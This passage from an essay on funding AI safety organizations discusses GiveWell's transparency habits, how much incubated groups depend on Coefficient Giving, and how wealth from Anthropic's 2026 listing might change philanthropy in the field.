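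AI safety funders could still adopt some of GiveWell's habits. GiveWell wrote down its forecasts before the incubator had done anything, so it can't quietly change what counts as success. It has published its own mistakes, such as failing to speak to anyone in Liberia before it made the first grant there. The $1.2 million for Liberia was an exit grant, to let Evidence Action finish properly when GiveWell expected to stop paying. If AI safety funders promised founders a few months of salary whenever they closed their organizations for good reasons, founders would have less to lose by reporting bad news honestly.

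Nobody seems to have published a figure for how much of the money behind incubated AI safety organizations comes from one source. The cases suggest that a founder can probably start without Coefficient Giving's money but may find it hard to grow without it. Luthien, Coordinal and Wiser Human all got their first money from small donors or investors. But Coordinal closed after Coefficient Giving refused it $1 million, and Kairos and Redwood Research have both grown on Coefficient Giving's money, $36 million of it in Redwood's case.

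### After Anthropic's listing

That may change soon. Stan reports that in September 2026 Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, predicted that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic listed in November at a value of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and many employees have become rich enough to make large gifts.

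It isn't clear how much of this will go to AI safety, since charities for global health and animal welfare hope for a share too. But even a small part would be large for a field where an organization's survival can depend on $1 million. With more money available, duplicated payrolls would matter less in choosing between a new organization and an existing one than they do now, and the time of the few people able to lead a project would matter more. That favors new organizations only where they make better use of such people than existing ones do.

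More donors would give founders other places to apply when one funder rejects them. They wouldn't necessarily bring more independent judgment, because busy new donors may ask the same few grantmakers for advice. The new donors' wealth would also rise and fall together. If Anthropic's shares lost half their value, its founders' pledge would shrink to $56 billion and its employees would have less to give at the same time. Stan adds that outside scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on those companies' share prices. An organization that investigates Anthropic might also have to consider carefully whether to take money from the company's staff.

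Many of those employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Kairos Labs is due to open early that year, so its first founders will probably need money before much of the new wealth is available.
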